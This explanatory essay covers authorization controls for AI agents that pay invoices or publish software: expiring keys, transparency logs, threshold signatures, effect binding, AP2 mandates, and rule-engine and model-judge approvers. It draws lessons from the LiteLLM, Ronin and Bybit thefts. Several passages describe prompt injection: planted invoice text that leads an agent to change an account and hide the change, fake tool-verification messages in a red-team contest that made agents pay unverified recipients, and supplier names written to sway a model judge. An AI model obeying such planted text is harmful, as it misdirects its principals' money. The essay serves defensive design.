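Making permissions expire unless someone renews them reduces reliance on revocation. Eurasia Review's *AI Writes The Code, Who Controls The Update?* mentions The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates that uses expiring metadata and separate signing roles. If LiteLLM's master key had expired after 30 days, it would have stopped working in June, even though everyone had forgotten about it.

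### Transparency logs

A company can revoke a key only after learning that something is wrong. A transparency log helps with this by keeping a public record of certificates or signatures that nobody can quietly edit. It typically uses a Merkle tree, which combines all the entries into one hash:

1. The log hashes each entry.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains.

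Changing or deleting any entry changes the root. To prove that a log with eight entries contains a particular one, the operator supplies three other hashes, and anyone can recompute the root from those hashes and the entry. A log with a billion entries needs about 30. The operator can also prove that today's log extends yesterday's. Outsiders have to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could otherwise show different logs to different people.

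According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the attacker used one engineer's account to delete LiteLLM's records of its release jobs, which limited the evidence available to investigators. Deleting records from a public log, by contrast, would leave signs that others can detect.

A log entry doesn't show whether a signature was legitimate. If a thief signs with a stolen identity, the log records a valid signature from the victim. Someone at the victim company has to notice the entry and know that no one there made the signature. Outsiders identified 11 of the 27 certificates that DigiCert tied to its attacker, after finding them on malware. Browsers require website certificates to appear in public logs, but no comparable rule covers code-signing certificates, so DigiCert's customers had no complete public list to check for certificates in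 their own names.

Detection also takes time. An outside researcher reported the malicious LiteLLM release 27 minutes after it appeared, and PyPI withdrew it after 104 minutes. Help Net Security gives an estimate of 23 million downloads a week, or nearly 240,000 in 104 minutes at the average rate. Many of those would have been older versions, so the number of victims was probably much lower. A response within two hours is quick for software, but it would come too late to stop a payment that settles in seconds.

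A verifier can prevent some damage by checking the record before it acts. Help Net Security reports that the build records for LiteLLM's container image named the lookalike repository as the source. A customer whose computer compared that name with the correct one could have rejected the image. A payment gate could similarly delay large payments for an hour after they appear in a log, so that someone can object.

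### Quorums and threshold signatures

A company can also use a quorum rule, which requires a set number of separate signers, at least two, to approve an action before it goes ahead. An attacker who steals one key then can't authorize an action with it alone.

In the simplest form of shared signing authority, each signer has a key and the verifier counts signatures. If a company requires approval from two of its three finance managers, the bank checks for valid signatures from two different managers. A threshold signature enforces the same rule with a single public key. The managers hold shares of one signing key, and any two of them can jointly make an ordinary signature.

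For example, a signing key of 7 can be split among the three managers using a line that has the value 7 at position 0, such as 7 + 3*x*. The managers receive the line's values at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Two points determine a line, so any two managers could work out the key. The first two would calculate 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. One point fits many lines, and real schemes use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

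The managers don't have to reassemble the key to sign. For an Ed25519 signature, they can compute the number *S* = *r* + *h*·*a* in two parts, where *a* is the signing key and *h* the hash. Let the first two managers have shares *a*₁ and *a*₂, so that *a* = 2*a*₁ − *a*₂. Each picks a secret number, *r*₁ or *r*₂, whose sum serves as *r*. They then compute:

- *S*₁ = *r*₁ + 2*h*·*a*₁
- *S*₂ = *r*₂ − *h*·*a*₂

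Adding the two gives *r* + *h*·*a*, the required *S*. The full key never exists on either manager's computer. Practical protocols such as FROST add steps to stop a dishonest signer from exploiting the choice of secret numbers.

The bank can check a threshold signature without changing its verifier, but it can't tell which managers signed, so separate signatures are better for working out who approved a bad payment. If one computer generates the key and splits it into shares, that computer briefly has the whole key, so in careful designs the signers generate their shares together.

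Quorums can also reduce mistakes. Suppose each of two signers wrongly approves 1% of bad requests. If their errors are independent, the chance that both approve a particular bad request is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

That is one bad request in 10,000. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a false entry in the supplier database that both signers consult, misleads both of them in 0.5% of cases. In the remaining 99.5%, they make independent errors as before. The chance becomes:

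0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 = 0.0050995, or about 0.51%

About 51 bad requests in 10,000 now get through, nearly all because of the shared cause. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Sandia gave its two safety subsystems separate strong links and unrelated signals to guard against such failures.

Adding signers does little to prevent errors that share a cause, and it makes the system harder to use. The table below uses the same error rates and assumes each signer is independently unavailable 5% of the time. For the two-of-three rule, all three signers review every request.

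| Rule | Bad requests passed, independent errors | Bad requests passed, with the shared cause | Requests delayed because too few signers are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signer | 1% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 0.51% | 9.8% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.53% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 0.50% | 14.3% |

With the shared cause of error, adding a third mandatory signer reduces the error rate only from 0.51% to 0.50% but increases the number of delayed requests by about half. Giving one of the two signers a different source of information would help much more. When thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, several people approved the transfer, but they all relied on the same compromised web interface.

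### Signers who were not separate

The calculation above covers honest signers who make mistakes. An attacker will look for the easiest way to control enough signers, so the number of separate break-ins required matters more than the total number of signers.

LiteLLM normally required an authorized engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve it. In the week of the October attack, it let any two engineers start and approve a release so that it could publish fixes more often. According to The Hacker News, the attacker had already used the owner's token to run jobs designed to capture two engineers' tokens. The attacker then started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. A single leaked master key had led to both tokens, so one attacker could meet the two-person requirement.

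The office device resembled Sandia's separate component because somebody had to be physically present to use it. It might have stopped the release, but the attacker had an owner's powers and had already overridden other protections on the repository. The outcome would have depended on whether an owner could also turn off the device requirement remotely.

The theft from the Ronin bridge in March 2022 followed a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its online game Axie Infinity, and the bridge held cryptocurrency for people who moved it to Ronin from Ethereum. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approved transactions.

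Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. An attacker got into its systems through a targeted phishing attack on an employee and gained control of all four, but needed five signatures. The fifth came from a validator belonging to the Axie DAO, an organization of the game's users. In November 2021, the DAO had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to help with a heavy load of transactions. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the attacker used it to get the DAO's signature through Sky Mavis' systems.

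The attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Together they were worth roughly $600 million. Every withdrawal had the five required signatures. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw funds.

Ronin required signatures from five validators, and no organization ran that many, so an attacker should have had to compromise at least two organizations. The leftover permission reduced that to one. Sky Mavis responded by raising the requirement to eight signatures. The same attacker would then have needed three more signatures from the four remaining validators, but the extra protection would still have depended on who could sign for those validators.

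## Whether the approved action is the one that executes

A company can keep its signing keys safe and its signers separate and still pay the wrong account if the payment its approvers sign differs from the one they see. In the invoice example, the finance manager reads a payee and an amount on a screen and presses a button, but the signature covers a string of bytes that nobody can check by eye. The protection it gives depends on whether the software displayed those bytes accurately and on what happens to the request after the manager approves it.

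A signature can authorize any payment the company is able to make, whereas a unique signal means only "enable". Something therefore has to show the signer which payment they are authorizing.

### What you see is what you sign

In the late 1990s, cryptographers working on legally binding signatures for pan-European projects named the requirement "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). A system meets it if nobody can change the meaning of a signed message and the message contains nothing hidden from the signer.

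In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues describe the statement "what you see is what you sign" as "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees a document's bits, only one of their possible representations. The same file can mean different things on two computers if one substitutes a different font. A document with a live field, such as a figure fetched from elsewhere, can show new text even though the signed bits stay the same.

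Engineers have tried to control what the signer sees as well as the bits being signed. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* describes a trustworthy viewer for XML documents. In another design, a trusted part of the computer draws a picture of the document on the screen, and the user signs that picture.

These measures help only if the viewer accurately shows what is being signed. In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh point out that a signature's security depends on the integrity of the computer running the signing application as well as on the algorithm. People may sign on computers they don't control, and others can have strong financial incentives to manipulate those computers.

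Someone who controls the display can show the manager the genuine invoice while sending the signing device a different payment. The manager's own key will sign that payment, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a key or forge anything. Afterwards, no one can tell from the signature alone whether the manager agreed to the payment or was shown something else. Josang and Alfayyadh warn that such a breach can wrongly make a signer liable or wrongly release one from liability.

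With an AI agent, the untrustworthy display may be the agent's own chat window. If the agent asks "Shall I pay Acme Ltd $10,000?", the same model writes both the question and the payment request. A planted instruction that makes the model change the account number can also make it hide the change from the user. Even without a planted instruction, a model that has misread the invoice will probably describe it wrongly too.

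### Dynamic linking in European payments

European payment rules have dealt with a version of this problem for years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers what banks and other payment firms must do when customers pay electronically. The customer proves their identity with at least two kinds of evidence (something they know, something they have or something they are), which produces an authentication code. For remote payments, Article 5 adds a requirement called dynamic linking:

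- The payer must know the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to that amount and that payee.
- The code that the bank accepts must match the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- Any change to either one must invalidate the code.

An ordinary one-time password isn't tied to a particular payment, so a fraudster who tricks someone into revealing the six digits can use them to approve any payment. A code computed from $10,000 and Acme's account fails if the amount is changed to $100,000 or the money is redirected to another account. Each code works only once. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) leave the choice of technology open and list digital signatures as one option.

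The rule also requires banks to protect the authenticity and integrity of what the payer sees while the system generates, transmits and uses the code. If the payer's phone handles both the evidence and the code, the bank must plan for somebody taking over the phone, for example by running the sensitive parts in a separate secure environment.

The link covers only the amount and the payee, though, so a change to the invoice number or the payment date wouldn't invalidate the code. For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total and to the payees, but according to a question published by the European Banking Authority, one batch file might contain thousands of account numbers. Checking 2,000 of them at five seconds each would take a payer almost three hours.

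Many payments are also exempt. A payer can put a payee on a trusted list, and the bank may then accept payments to that payee without a new code. Creating or changing the list requires full authentication, so the payer may have given the relevant approval months before a payment. Banks may also skip the code for payments of up to 30 euros, within limits on their number or total, and for dedicated corporate payment systems if the authorities consider those at least as secure. The company in the invoice example might well use such a system, and it would then have to create the link itself.

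The rule assumes that the payer reads the screen. If an agent operated the banking app and entered the code for its user, the code could match the payment even though no person had seen the payee.

### Binding an approval to one payment

Effect binding extends dynamic linking to the whole action, so that an approval covers one exact effect and is void for any other. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe a design for agents in which a gateway, running on a machine that the agent can't reach, handles every consequential tool call. They say that the basic idea isn't new. For the $10,000 invoice, it works like this:

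1. The gateway rewrites the agent's request in a canonical form, which is the only permitted way of writing that request. Here it contains the action (pay), the company's account, the supplier's account, the amount (1,000,000 cents), the currency (US dollars) and the invoice number. The gateway stores this form.
2. The gateway hashes the canonical form.
3. Trusted code in the gateway uses the canonical form to write the text that the manager sees. If the manager also sees the agent's explanation, it appears in a separate area with a label saying that it is untrusted.
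4. The gateway combines the hash with a one-time number and an expiry time, and the manager's device signs the result.
5. The gateway checks the signature, the expiry time and the one-time number. It then executes the request it stored at the start and marks the number as used.

In symbols, with *n* for the one-time number, *t* for the expiry time and H for a hash function, one way to do this is:

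- *d* = Canon(request)
- *h* = H(*d*)
- *c* = H(*h*, *n*, *t*)
- *s* = Sign(*sk*, *c*)

The manager's text, the signature and the payment all come from *d*, so the agent can't change one of them without changing the others.

#### What each step prevents

Without a canonical form, two programs can read the same request differently. A German supplier's invoice might give the amount as "10.000", which means ten thousand in Germany and ten in the United States. If the display program and the payment program followed different conventions, the manager would approve ten dollars and the company would pay ten thousand. Writing the amount in whole cents avoids this.

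The canonical form must also contain everything that determines the action's effect. If it names only "Acme Ltd" and the payment system looks up the account number after approval, anyone who can edit the supplier database before the lookup can redirect the payment. The form should therefore include the account number.

The device could sign the entire canonical form instead of its hash, but many devices sign only a short value. Replacing the hash with another short value, such as "request 4417", is risky because the manager's signature would then cover only a label. Anyone who could edit the record under that label could change the payment without invalidating the signature.

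If trusted code doesn't write the text the manager sees, the manager approves the agent's description of the payment. The signature, hash and stored request may then all be correct for a payment the manager never saw. The trusted text also has to include enough detail to distinguish different requests. If a screen showed only the last four digits of an account number, one in every 10,000 accounts would look the same as the intended one.

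Without the one-time number, a single approval could pay the invoice twice. This can happen even without an attacker, because programs often resend a request when they don't receive a reply. The gateway has to check the number and mark it as used in one indivisible operation. Otherwise two copies that arrive together could both pass the check before the gateway marks the number as used. Without the expiry time, an approval from March could release money in June, after the company has canceled the order.

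Executing the stored request prevents the agent from changing the payment after approval. If the gateway instead told the agent "approved" and waited for it to send the payment again, the agent could send a different one. A gateway that has to accept a second copy should hash that copy and compare the result with the hash the manager signed.

Even with every step in place, the same request can have different effects at different times. If the invoice is in euros and the company pays from a dollar account, the cost depends on the exchange rate when it pays. The canonical form could include a maximum dollar amount, and the gateway could refuse the payment if the cost exceeds it.

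#### Looser forms of binding

Some proposals bind less than the whole action. SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, recommends a "signed intent digest". The software around the model hashes the user's original request together with the type of operation it calls for. Each tool then checks that it is about to perform that type of operation. This would stop an agent that is supposed to summarize a document from changing a customer's email address. It would do less for an agent that is supposed to pay an invoice, because a payment to the wrong account is the same type of operation.

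Kale also suggests splitting high-impact actions into a draft and a commit. The agent prepares the draft, and a separate tool confirms that it is recent and valid before executing it. Human approval is optional, but without it, a misled agent might be able to create a draft and commit it immediately. If a human must approve the draft and the draft cannot be changed, the system comes close to executing only the stored request.

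### What a passkey signs

Many people already own a device that could sign these approvals, because it holds their passkeys. A passkey is a key pair for logging in to a website or app. The device, usually a phone or a small security key, stores the signing key and uses it after checking a fingerprint, a face or a PIN.

To log someone in, a website sends the device a challenge, normally a random number. The device signs data that includes a hash of the challenge and the website's address. A payment gateway can send *c* as the challenge, so that an ordinary passkey signature also covers the payment. The gateway can also reject a signature that the manager made on a lookalike website, because the signed data includes that website's address.

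A standard passkey device signs the challenge without displaying it. The manager sees a fingerprint request, and the payment details come from whatever web page or app started the process. If the gateway supplies that page and the manager opens it on a phone, an attacker would have to compromise the gateway or the phone to change the details shown. If the page is in a browser that the agent controls, the passkey adds little, because the agent could show one payment and pass on the challenge for another.

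According to Kodathala and colleagues, anyone with the public key can confirm that the manager's device signed a particular hash. To conclude that the manager saw the payment, they must also trust the page that displayed it. A company that keeps signatures as evidence should therefore also record which version of the display code was running.

### Signed mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies these ideas to shopping. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates version 0.2 to April 28, 2026, and the protocol's documentation still described that version in late August.

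AP2 starts from a pessimistic view of agents. Its security notes, in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, assume that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treat every language model in the system as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorized. When the user is present, a purchase goes roughly as follows:

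1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
2. The agent prepares two mandates. A checkout mandate tells the merchant that the agent may buy this cart. A payment mandate tells the payment companies that the agent may pay for it, and contains the payee, the amount and the card or account to use. Each mandate contains a hash of the merchant's signed checkout.
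3. A "Trusted Surface", such as a wallet app, shows the contents of the mandates to the user, checks the user's identity and signs them.
4. The payment company that holds the user's card details verifies the payment mandate before it releases a payment token. The merchant verifies the checkout mandate, and compares its hash with the latest version of the cart.

If the merchant raises the price after the user approves, the hash no longer matches and the purchase fails. For the same reason, an agent can't attach the payment mandate to a different cart. The Trusted Surface must not use a language model, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code to do all verification, even at companies that otherwise use AI. In a second mode, the user approves a set of limits in advance, and the agent later signs the exact purchase with its own key.

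UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which describes how to use AP2 within a broader shopping protocol, adds two checks. The platform must verify the merchant's signature before it shows the checkout to the user. The merchant must also refuse to complete a purchase without a checkout mandate, so in this flow the merchant acts as a verifier before the purchase executes.

#### What AP2 leaves to the integrator

AP2 specifies what the parties sign and check, but a lot of its protection depends on how a company builds the Trusted Surface. The surface can be a non-AI part of the shopping agent's own app, and one company can fill every role in the protocol. In one arrangement, the agent's provider signs mandates with its own key instead of the user's. AP2 then requires the provider to ensure that the agent can neither reach that key nor use it without going through the Trusted Surface, but doesn't specify how.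 The merchant sees a valid signature whether or not the provider has met this requirement.

The documentation includes a sample request that keeps the text for the confirmation screen separate from the mandate to be signed, so a user could read one amount and sign another if the two differ. In the sample they agree, with "USD 150.00" in one and 15,000 cents in the other. Under the rules, the Trusted Surface shows the contents of the mandate, so a developer who starts from the sample should generate the text from the mandate or compare the two before signing.

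The expiry time is optional in both mandates, so a company that wants approvals to lapse has to set one. AP2 doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, what details the checkout contains or how the parties resolve a dispute. If a user asks for running shoes but approves hiking boots without noticing, both mandates for the boots will be valid.

There is little evidence yet of how well companies handle these choices. In July 2026, a tracker by Lumar, a company that sells website analysis, listed AP2 as in early pilots, with no verified production use by a third party.

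### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, even though every approval they needed carried a genuine signature. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says they took $1.46 billion and that major news reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever.

Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, a store of cryptocurrency whose keys are normally kept offline. According to Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, moving money out of it required at least three signers. Bybit's staff prepared and approved these transactions through Safe{Wallet}, a web interface run by another company. Investigators' and analysts' accounts give this sequence:

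1. Earlier that month, a Safe{Wallet} developer fell for a social engineering attack, which let the attackers into his computer. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* says that they stole temporary access tokens for Safe{Wallet}'s cloud account, which got them past its multi-factor login. They worked during the developer's usual hours to avoid notice.
2. The attackers changed the code of the web interface. It still worked normally for everyone else, and misbehaved only when Bybit's signers were about to approve a transaction from the cold wallet.
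3. Bybit's signers began a routine transfer to a "warm wallet". The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* quotes the security firm Sygnia, which investigated the theft, as saying that the attackers "intervened and manipulated the transaction".
4. The interface showed the signers the transfer they expected, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.
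5. The attackers emptied the wallet. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that the malicious code disappeared from Safe{Wallet}'s servers two minutes after the attack.

CTech reported that Sygnia found the attack did not start with a breach of Bybit's own systems. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

The blockchain executed exactly the transaction that the signers had signed. The failure came earlier, when every signer in the quorum saw one transaction on screen and signed a different one.

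Rivas and colleagues say that the signers approved the transaction without carefully checking its contents, but checking would have been difficult. Such signers usually keep their keys on small hardware devices with their own screens. Some models can show the individual fields of a transaction, while on others the owner signs without seeing them, which is known as blind signing. Even a screen that showed the fields would have contained long strings of code that few people can interpret. Bybit had also approved a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type in January, so the type alone might not have alarmed a careful signer.

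Safe{Wallet}'s server might have caught the mismatch. Rivas and colleagues infer that it received the original transaction together with a signature for the altered one, and accepted both. They confirmed that the current version rejects that combination.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends checking each transaction on a second, secure computer. A script there computes the transaction's hash, and the signer compares it with the hash shown on the hardware device. This works because an altered web interface can't affect the second computer's calculation. The check is demanding, though, because signers have to compare every character of a long, random-looking string correctly each time.

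Rivas and colleagues would rather make the transaction readable. Bybit's wallet could run arbitrary code, but Bybit mostly needed it to transfer money. A wallet limited to transfers would have let the signers' devices show an amount and a destination in plain terms. Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that checks signed transactions against the company's policies.

The same advice applies to a gateway for an AI agent. A gateway that can only pay invoices can show the manager everything that matters in a few lines. If it can run any program the agent writes, the manager can't reliably learn what the program does from a short description. Software releases have the same problem, because a correct package name and file hash don't show what the program does.

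### Attention and judgment

An accurate description seems to help approvers, at least when they are language models. Kodathala and colleagues found that 15 models acting as approvers caught 98% of manipulated requests when trusted code wrote the description and 30% when it didn't. The researchers were testing their own design. They had no human subjects, so the result doesn't show how much a human approver would benefit. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled bad ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

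The description is useful only if someone reads it. Suppose the manager approves 300 invoices a day and spends 20 seconds on each, which takes 100 minutes. If one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, the manager sees a bad one about every three working days. Most people would find it hard to keep reading account numbers closely under those conditions. Effect binding guarantees that the company pays the account shown on the screen, whether or not the manager has checked it.

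Asking for fewer approvals would help the manager concentrate, but automated rules would then have to handle the remaining cases. Requiring the manager to retype the amount, or to wait ten seconds before approving, might slow a hasty decision, but either step could also become another habit.

An attentive manager can still approve a harmful action that the trusted display describes accurately. If the planted sentence in the invoice has replaced Acme's account number with a fraudster's, the display will show the fraudster's number. The manager probably doesn't know Acme's number by heart and may see nothing wrong. For this reason, Kodathala and colleagues describe an independent approval as "necessary rather than sufficient."

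The gateway can make the decision easier by adding facts from the company's records. For example, it could show the manager that the last 14 payments to Acme went to a different account, or that the company has already paid an invoice with this number. The agent must not be able to edit those records, and somebody has to keep them accurate. The manager might then call Acme on a number from the company's files, which would expose the fraud. A call to the number on the invoice might reach the fraudster.

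## The component that decides when to sign

A manager who has to approve 300 invoices a day can't study each one, so a company whose agents request many actions will probably let a program make most of the decisions about what to sign. That program becomes the authorizer, and an attacker who can't forge a signature or reach the signing service may still be able to influence what the program reads.

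The component that decides when to sign can be a set of fixed rules, a language model that judges requests, or a checker that requires a mathematical proof. What a valid signature shows depends on which of these made the decision and who could alter its inputs.

### Fixed rules

The Open Agent Passport, the signed credential that lists what an agent may do, works with a rule engine. According to Uchibeke, the engine checks five things before a tool call runs:

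1. The agent's passport is active.
2. The passport covers this kind of action.
3. A policy exists for this kind of action.
4. The passport's assurance level is high enough for the policy. Levels run from a self-declared identity up to checks of government ID and bank statements.
5. No rule in the policy forbids the request.

The engine refuses the call if any check fails, and it signs a record of its decision either way. Its rules can only compare numbers and look up values in lists, so the same request under the same policy always gets the same answer. A typical policy has three to eight rules. The design also lets the engine refer a call to a human approver, but the reference software did not yet include this in March 2026.

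The engine reads the tool name, the call parameters, the passport and the policy. It does not read the email or chat that led to the request, so nothing written there can directly affect its decision. Company staff write the policy and set the limits, but the agent fills in the parameters.

Uchibeke's sample refund policy restricts the amount, the currency and the reason code. An agent gains nothing by understating the amount, because the customer then receives the smaller sum. But the reason code is only a claim. If the approved list includes a code for damaged goods, a misled agent can choose it even when nothing was damaged.

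A signed approval from this engine therefore shows that the parameters broke none of the rules, but not that the claims in them are true or who asked for the payment. *aiAuthZ*, which describes a competing system, points out that the passport authenticates the agent and not the person behind each message. The competing system requires every incoming message to carry a code computed with the sender's secret key, which makes it harder for an outsider to give the agent orders in the manager's name.

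The engine evaluates each call separately, so a payment split into smaller ones can get past a limit. The design in *Insuring Every Action* keeps a running budget instead. It sorts actions into seven classes using the tool's technical specification, not the model's own text, and deducts from a reserve for the riskier ones. When too little of the reserve remains, a large payment becomes a draft for a person to approve. Payments up to a fixed cap don't reduce the reserve, though, so the company has to set the cap low enough to tolerate many such payments.

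### Two tests of the Open Agent Passport

Uchibeke, who founded the company that builds the passport system, tested it in a public contest and published the results in March 2026. Participants chatted with an AI banking agent and tried to talk it into transferring money. The contest produced 4,437 authorization decisions in 1,151 sessions. The main comparison is between two policies:

- Under a permissive policy, which allowed payments to anyone up to a high limit, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded, or 74.6%.
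- Under a restrictive policy, which gave the agent no ability to pay, none of 879 attempts succeeded. A $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

Both cases used the same agent, interface and passport system and differed only in policy, so the comparison doesn't show what signing contributed. The zero follows directly from the restrictive policy, which would have blocked every honest payment too. Under the permissive policy, the engine received 586 requests and allowed 581, as the policy required, so the 74.6% isn't a failure of the engine. In the other 202 attempts, the agent's model never requested a transfer. Participants also chose which level to attack, so the two groups may have differed in skill or persistence.

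In a more informative follow-up, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models in a simulated bank, with the rule check switched on and off. At three of the five levels, the policy allowed payments only to some recipients. At those levels, money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. Payments still succeeded in 25,370 of the runs with the check, so it did not work by blocking them all.

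Of the 140 forbidden transfers, 112 resulted from participants pasting in a fake message that looked like output from the bank's recipient-verification tool. Seven of the 14 models sometimes treated the message as real and paid a recipient that nobody had verified. With the check on, the fake message never worked, because the engine compared the actual recipient with the list and didn't use the conversation.

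The test recorded no failures in 790 attack sessions, so the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/790, or 0.38% per session. Uchibeke also cautions that a permitted payment may still be illegitimate. The policy allowed more than 25,000 payments, all to approved recipients, even though every request in the test came from an attack.

The follow-up isolates the effect of the check, but not of the signature. An unsigned yes or no from the same engine, in the same place, would presumably have blocked the same transfers. A signature becomes useful when the engine and the verifier are on different machines, because without one an attacker could send the verifier a false "yes".

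### Language models as judges

A rule engine won't detect an invoice for a service nobody ordered unless somebody has written a rule for it. A language model might detect it without such a rule by reading the invoice, the related emails and the payment history. The signing service could then sign whenever the model classified the payment as legitimate.

However, outsiders write some of that text. An attacker can hide instructions to the judge in an invoice as easily as instructions to the agent. A company can set the model to give the same answer each time it reads the same text, but Uchibeke notes that an attacker could still find inputs that shift its decisions. Repeatable answers might even help the attacker, since a text that causes a wrong decision once will cause it again.

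The company could show the judge only a few fields from the company's own records, but this would hide much of the evidence that made the judge useful. Even a short field can carry a message to the judge, because a fraudster could register as a supplier under the name "Acme Ltd (payment approved by finance)".

Measured performance varies widely. In the test by Kodathala and colleagues, model approvers' catch rate depended heavily on whether trusted code had described the request. In Uchibeke's follow-up, two models read transcripts of the replayed attacks. Grok 4.6 identified 99.1% of the confirmed forbidden transfers, and Mistral Medium 3.5 identified 64.4%. These models were auditing finished runs, not authorizing payments. The participants had written their attacks for the banking agent, so a judge that attackers target directly would probably do worse. Uchibeke had also planned to compare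 the judges with human reviewers but didn't complete the comparison.

A signature based on a judge model's approval shows that a particular model output "yes" for a particular text. Investigating the decision later requires both the text and the exact version of the model, so the company should keep a record of both.

The safest arrangement is to let the judge refuse a request or refer it to a person, but never approve one that the rules forbid. An attacker who fools the judge can then do only what the rules already allow. The drawback is that some legitimate payments will have to wait for a person to review them.

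### Checkers that demand a proof

A rule engine computes whether a request meets a condition. Gabbay proposes a certificate of validity, where the requester instead supplies a proof that the request meets it. This can help if the calculation is long or uses data that the verifier shouldn't see.

The method turns a written condition into an arithmetic expression that equals zero when the condition holds and is positive when it doesn't:

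- "*x* equals *y*" becomes (*x* − *y*)².
- "Both conditions hold" becomes the sum of their expressions.
- "At least one condition holds" becomes the product of their expressions.

Suppose a payment *p* must equal the amount *o* on the purchase order, and the account *a* must be one of two approved accounts, numbered 7 and 12. The condition becomes:

(*p* − *o*)² + (*a* − 7)² × (*a* − 12)²

Paying the right amount to account 7 gives 0 + 0 × 25 = 0, so the condition holds. Redirecting the payment to account 9 gives 0 + 4 × 9 = 36, so the condition fails.

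Multi-step calculations also work, but the requester has to supply the steps. In Gabbay's example, a record that correctly states 2² = 4 still fails if it leaves out 2¹ = 2, the step that result depends on.

Existing cryptographic systems can produce a short proof that somebody knows values for which an expression of this kind equals zero. The verifier checks the proof without repeating the calculation and, in some versions, without learning the private values. Gabbay's certificate contains this proof, the action, the public data and an identifier for the policy.

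The weak point is that the prover supplies the private values, and the prover may be the agent itself. If the purchase order is private and nothing ties it to the company's records, an agent could invent an order for $10,000 and prove that the payment matches it. The company could prevent this by making the order amount public data and filling it in from its own records. It could instead require the purchasing department to sign each order, but the payment would then depend on that department's key and judgment.

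A valid certificate shows that the request satisfies the condition as written. The condition above doesn't mention delivery, so the certificate would be valid even if the goods never arrived. Gabbay adds that a certificate doesn't show that the software translating the policy is free of bugs, or that the proof system's settings were properly controlled. The scheme is still a proposal, and Gabbay lists testing the translation software and measuring the resources needed to produce proofs among the remaining work.

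#### Zero-knowledge authorization

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández describe a prototype of a related design that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent could use one to show that a payment is within a confidential spending limit. In the full model, each proof covers four conditions:

- The prover knows the secret behind the agent's public identifier. Otherwise, one agent could reuse another's proof.
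- The request matches a published hash. Otherwise, a proof for one payment could authorize a different one.
- The circumstances, such as the state of the account, match a second published hash. Otherwise, a proof made under one set of circumstances could serve under another.
- The request satisfies the policy. Otherwise, the proof would have nothing to do with permission.

The prototype doesn't yet cover the circumstances. Including startup time, it took about 0.35 seconds to make a proof and 0.31 seconds to check one, which would be fast enough for paying invoices. No outside cryptographer has audited it. The proof system needs a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret values from that setup could forge proofs. A company that adopts such a system to rely less on signing keys therefore has another secret to worry about.

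The proof concerns the request the agent committed to, but the runtime might execute a different one. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also warn that a valid proof can accompany a wrongly authorized request if the proof system does not encode the policy the organization intended.

### Several evaluators or a single policy engine

A single authorizer may overlook something. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes the Distributed Trust Framework, in which several evaluators vote on each high-risk request. The framework is for agents that change cloud systems, for example by shutting down a server.

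The framework first assembles a record of the proposed action, the current state of the system, the relevant policies, a risk rating and the broadest permission that an approval could grant. He and Yu call this record a "justification proof", but it is a structured file and proves nothing in Gabbay's mathematical sense. Every evaluator reads the record and signs a vote, and the framework applies these rules in order:

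1. If an evaluator with veto power rejects the request, or if enough others do, the request fails.
2. If enough evaluators approve it, the request passes.
3. In all other cases, the framework escalates the request for further review.

The prototype has seven evaluators of five kinds, including rule checkers, a simulator and a link to a human reviewer. A high-risk request needs four approvals from at least three kinds of evaluator. The framework then issues a credential for that one action, typically valid for five minutes if the action is destructive.

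He and Yu tested the framework on 10,000 synthetic requests, of which 2,400 were unsafe. It blocked or escalated all the unsafe requests, while a simple policy check let 336 through because its information was out of date or incomplete. He and Yu chose the unsafe cases themselves and claim only that the mechanism enforced its configured rules in a controlled test.

All the evaluators read the same record, so a false entry could mislead them all. As He and Yu acknowledge, evaluators that share a data source give less protection than their number suggests. This common-cause problem also affects human signers. He and Yu also assume that nobody has compromised the components that assemble the record, count the votes and issue the credential.

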